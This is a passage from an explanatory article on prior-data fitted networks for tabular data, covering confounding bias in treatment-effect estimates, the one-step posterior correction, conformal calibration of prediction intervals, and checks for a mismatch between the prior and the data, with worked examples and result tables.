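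Nagler's analysis assumes that rows are independent. *Depth Completion as In-Context Tabular Regression* (2026) treats the pixels of an image as rows, and these are not independent, so it uses the analysis only to form hypotheses. One hypothesis is that distance measurements near a pixel reduce the prediction error at that pixel more than the same number of measurements drawn at random.

### Biased estimates of treatment effects

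A mismatched prior can do more harm when the question is causal. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to them.

| Patients | Share treated | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 70% |

The drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, so its *average treatment effect* is 0.20. Yet 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 62 per cent of untreated patients, a difference of −0.04. Severity therefore distorts the raw comparison by 0.24.

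Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured this gap in the training tasks of three PFNs. They drew 512 data sets of 10,000 rows for each network, having first added treatments to TabPFN's tasks. The gaps clustered tightly around zero. This is a common problem with flexible priors, because randomly drawn rules for treatment and outcomes seldom depend on the same columns. A Bayesian with such a prior starts nearly sure that the raw comparison is about right, so the prior pulls the estimate for the drug towards −0.04.

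The resulting bias may never vanish, or may vanish more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which random error shrinks. Either way, the intervals end up narrow and in the wrong place. Melnychuk and colleagues can't calculate the size of the bias for a given PFN, because both the prior and the network are too complex.

Their remedy, the *one-step posterior correction*, needs two kinds of forecast for each patient: the expected outcome with and without treatment, μ₁(X) and μ₀(X), and the probability of receiving treatment, π(X). With A = 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y for the outcome, the corrected effect is the average over patients of

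μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + (A − π(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X))) × (Y − μ_A(X))

Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 0.58 for every patient with the drug and 0.62 without it. The first part of the formula averages −0.04. The rest adds the model's errors, giving the most weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their severity. A treated severe patient counts 1.25 times and a treated mild patient counts five times. The weighted errors add 0.12 from treated patients and 0.12 from untreated patients, so the corrected effect is exactly 0.20.

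Melnychuk and colleagues get a posterior by applying the formula to many sampled versions of the outcome and treatment rules, with random weights on the patients. They sample these rules with a martingale posterior, usually a version of Nagler and Rügamer's TabPFN hybrid.

By "frequentist consistency" they mean something stricter than convergence to the truth. In large samples, the whole posterior must match the bell-shaped distribution of the best classical estimator, so that the prior no longer matters. They give three conditions for this, drawing on an earlier theorem:

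- The error in μ times the error in 1/π must shrink faster than 1/√n. It is enough, for example, if each shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).
- The outcome errors must be bounded, and every kind of patient must have a real chance both of receiving the treatment and of not receiving it.
- The sampled rules must not be too flexible.

On synthetic data, TabPFN met the first condition only up to about 5,000 rows. The product of errors, multiplied by √n, fell until then and rose afterwards. The main difficulty was with treatment probabilities near 0 or 1, where a small error can greatly change a patient's weight. For example, predicting 0.04 instead of 0.02 halves the weight from 50 to 25.

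The table shows how far the posteriors were from perfect calibration on synthetic data with strong confounding. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst, but over 40 runs even a perfectly calibrated method would score about 0.14 by chance.

| Rows | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN hybrid | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN hybrid, corrected | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
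| CausalPFN | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CausalPFN, corrected | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

At 5,000 rows, the correction makes the TabPFN posterior much worse, although Melnychuk and colleagues say it always helps up to that size. Even the best corrected scores are well short of good calibration. CausalPFN's outcome estimates also got worse with more data, which is less surprising because it trained on at most about 2,000 rows.

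The correction matters less when confounding is mild. On 77 benchmark data sets built from real patient records, the corrected versions of TabPFN came closest to the classical distribution in 71 per cent of runs, while results for CausalPFN were mixed. The correction almost always helped when the gap between the true effect and the raw comparison exceeded about 0.25 standard deviations of the outcome.

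### Repairing intervals with held-out data

For ordinary forecasts there is a simpler repair that makes no assumption about the prior. *Conformal calibration* adjusts a network's intervals using labelled rows that it did not receive as context. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply it as follows, with a target of 95 per cent:

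1. Set aside 1,024 labelled rows.
2. Give each of them a score: the probability that the network assigned to outcomes at least as likely as the one that occurred.
3. Take the 974th smallest score as the cutoff.
4. For a new row, include every outcome whose score is at or below the cutoff. The result can be several separate intervals.

If the new row comes from the same source as the rows set aside, its score is equally likely to take any of 1,025 ranks. The probability that it falls at or below the cutoff is therefore at least 974/1,025, or 95.02 per cent, however bad the network is.

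Park and colleagues tested TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 with 1,536 labelled rows. The uncalibrated networks used all of them as context, while the calibrated ones used 512 as context and the rest for calibration. The group error in the table is the average distance between a subgroup's coverage and 95 per cent, in percentage points. For the step function, a synthetic signal that repeatedly jumps between two levels, the error uses coverage at single inputs instead of subgroups.

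| Data | Network | Coverage before | Coverage after | Group error before | Group error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | TabPFN-3 | 91.6% | 94.9% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Step function | TabICLv2 | 92.9% | 95.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Journal rankings | TabPFN-3 | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Journal rankings | TabICLv2 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Anime scores | TabPFN-3 | 88.5% | 95.0% | 6.6 | 2.4 |
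| Anime scores | TabICLv2 | 91.4% | 95.0% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Insurance claims | TabPFN-3 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Insurance claims | TabICLv2 | 93.8% | 95.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Calibration corrected the overall coverage every time. It helped subgroups less, because it applies the same cutoff to all of them. Raising the cutoff helps groups with too little coverage but gives too much to groups that already had enough. On the journal data, the coverage error fell in seven of ten groups for TabPFN-3 and in only five for TabICLv2. The intervals also got longer, by 26 per cent for TabPFN-3 on the same data.

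On the anime data, more context made the uncalibrated intervals worse. Increasing the context from 512 to 1,536 rows lowered coverage from 91.1 to 88.5 per cent for TabPFN-3 and from 94.0 to 91.4 per cent for TabICLv2. One would expect this if the forecasts were becoming more certain around a wrong model, but Park and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and coverage rose slightly on the other two real data sets.

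The guarantee disappears if new rows come from a different source. A cutoff calibrated on one hospital's patients promises nothing about another's.

### Checks for a mismatch

Someone with access to the generator can compare the context set with simulated training tasks. They can choose a few features relevant to the question, such as the largest jump between neighbouring readings, and compute them on the real data set and on a thousand simulated ones of the same size. If the real value is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones, the network was trained on little data like it. Melnychuk and colleagues' measurement of confounding is an example, although with real patients the true effect is unknown, so the gap has to be estimated. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the data fit the prior, because they may still be unusual in a feature that nobody checked.

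A user can check for a mismatch without the generator by giving the network 100 rows, then 200, then 400, and measuring the log loss on the same held-out rows each time, averaged over several shuffles. If the prior is right, an exact Bayesian's expected log loss never rises with more data, so a clear rise suggests a wrong prior or a failing network. In the dusty town, the log loss for a patient whose cough is unknown rises from 0.69 to 1.19 as the Bayesian becomes sure of an epidemic. If the rise begins near the largest context size used in training, the network is the more likely cause.

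Fixed bias is harder to spot because it makes the loss level off, which also happens when there is nothing left to learn. In the seed example, the loss at 20 degrees would settle only 0.007 nats above the best possible. To distinguish the two cases, it helps to fit a conventional model to the same rows and see whether it does better.

### What the remedies do to agreement with a prior

| Remedy | Effect on agreement with the training prior |
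|---|---|
| Keep only the nearest context points | Usually reduces it within the training range, because a Bayesian would use every point. Beyond that range there may be no agreement to lose. |
| Scale attention with log n | Changes the network but not the prior, so it can bring forecasts from long contexts closer to the Bayesian ones. |
| One-step posterior correction | Moves the posterior away from the prior's answer on purpose. |
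| Conformal calibration | Leaves the forecast distribution alone and changes only the interval. On one synthetic problem, TabPFN-3 itself would give the adjusted 95 per cent region a probability of about 97 per cent. |
| Fine-tune on related data sets | Moves the network towards a new prior that nobody has written down. |
| Change the generator and retrain | Replaces the prior with another explicit one, which an ideal network would match exactly. |

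Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights. After a short run, the forecasts may match neither the old prior nor the new one, so the consistency checks need repeating. Fine-tuning on the same table that the network later receives as context is riskier because it uses the evidence twice, which can make the forecasts overconfident.

A new generator avoids these problems if its author chooses its design using other data sets. Kobialka and colleagues suggest drawing two independent causal mechanisms for each training table, one for the inputs and one for the outcome. In the dusty town, the Bayesian would then learn nothing from coughing about how common the virus is, and would settle on 20 per cent instead of 80. However, the network could no longer learn from inputs without outcomes, which sometimes helps. They also propose training on tables in which the strength of the link varies.
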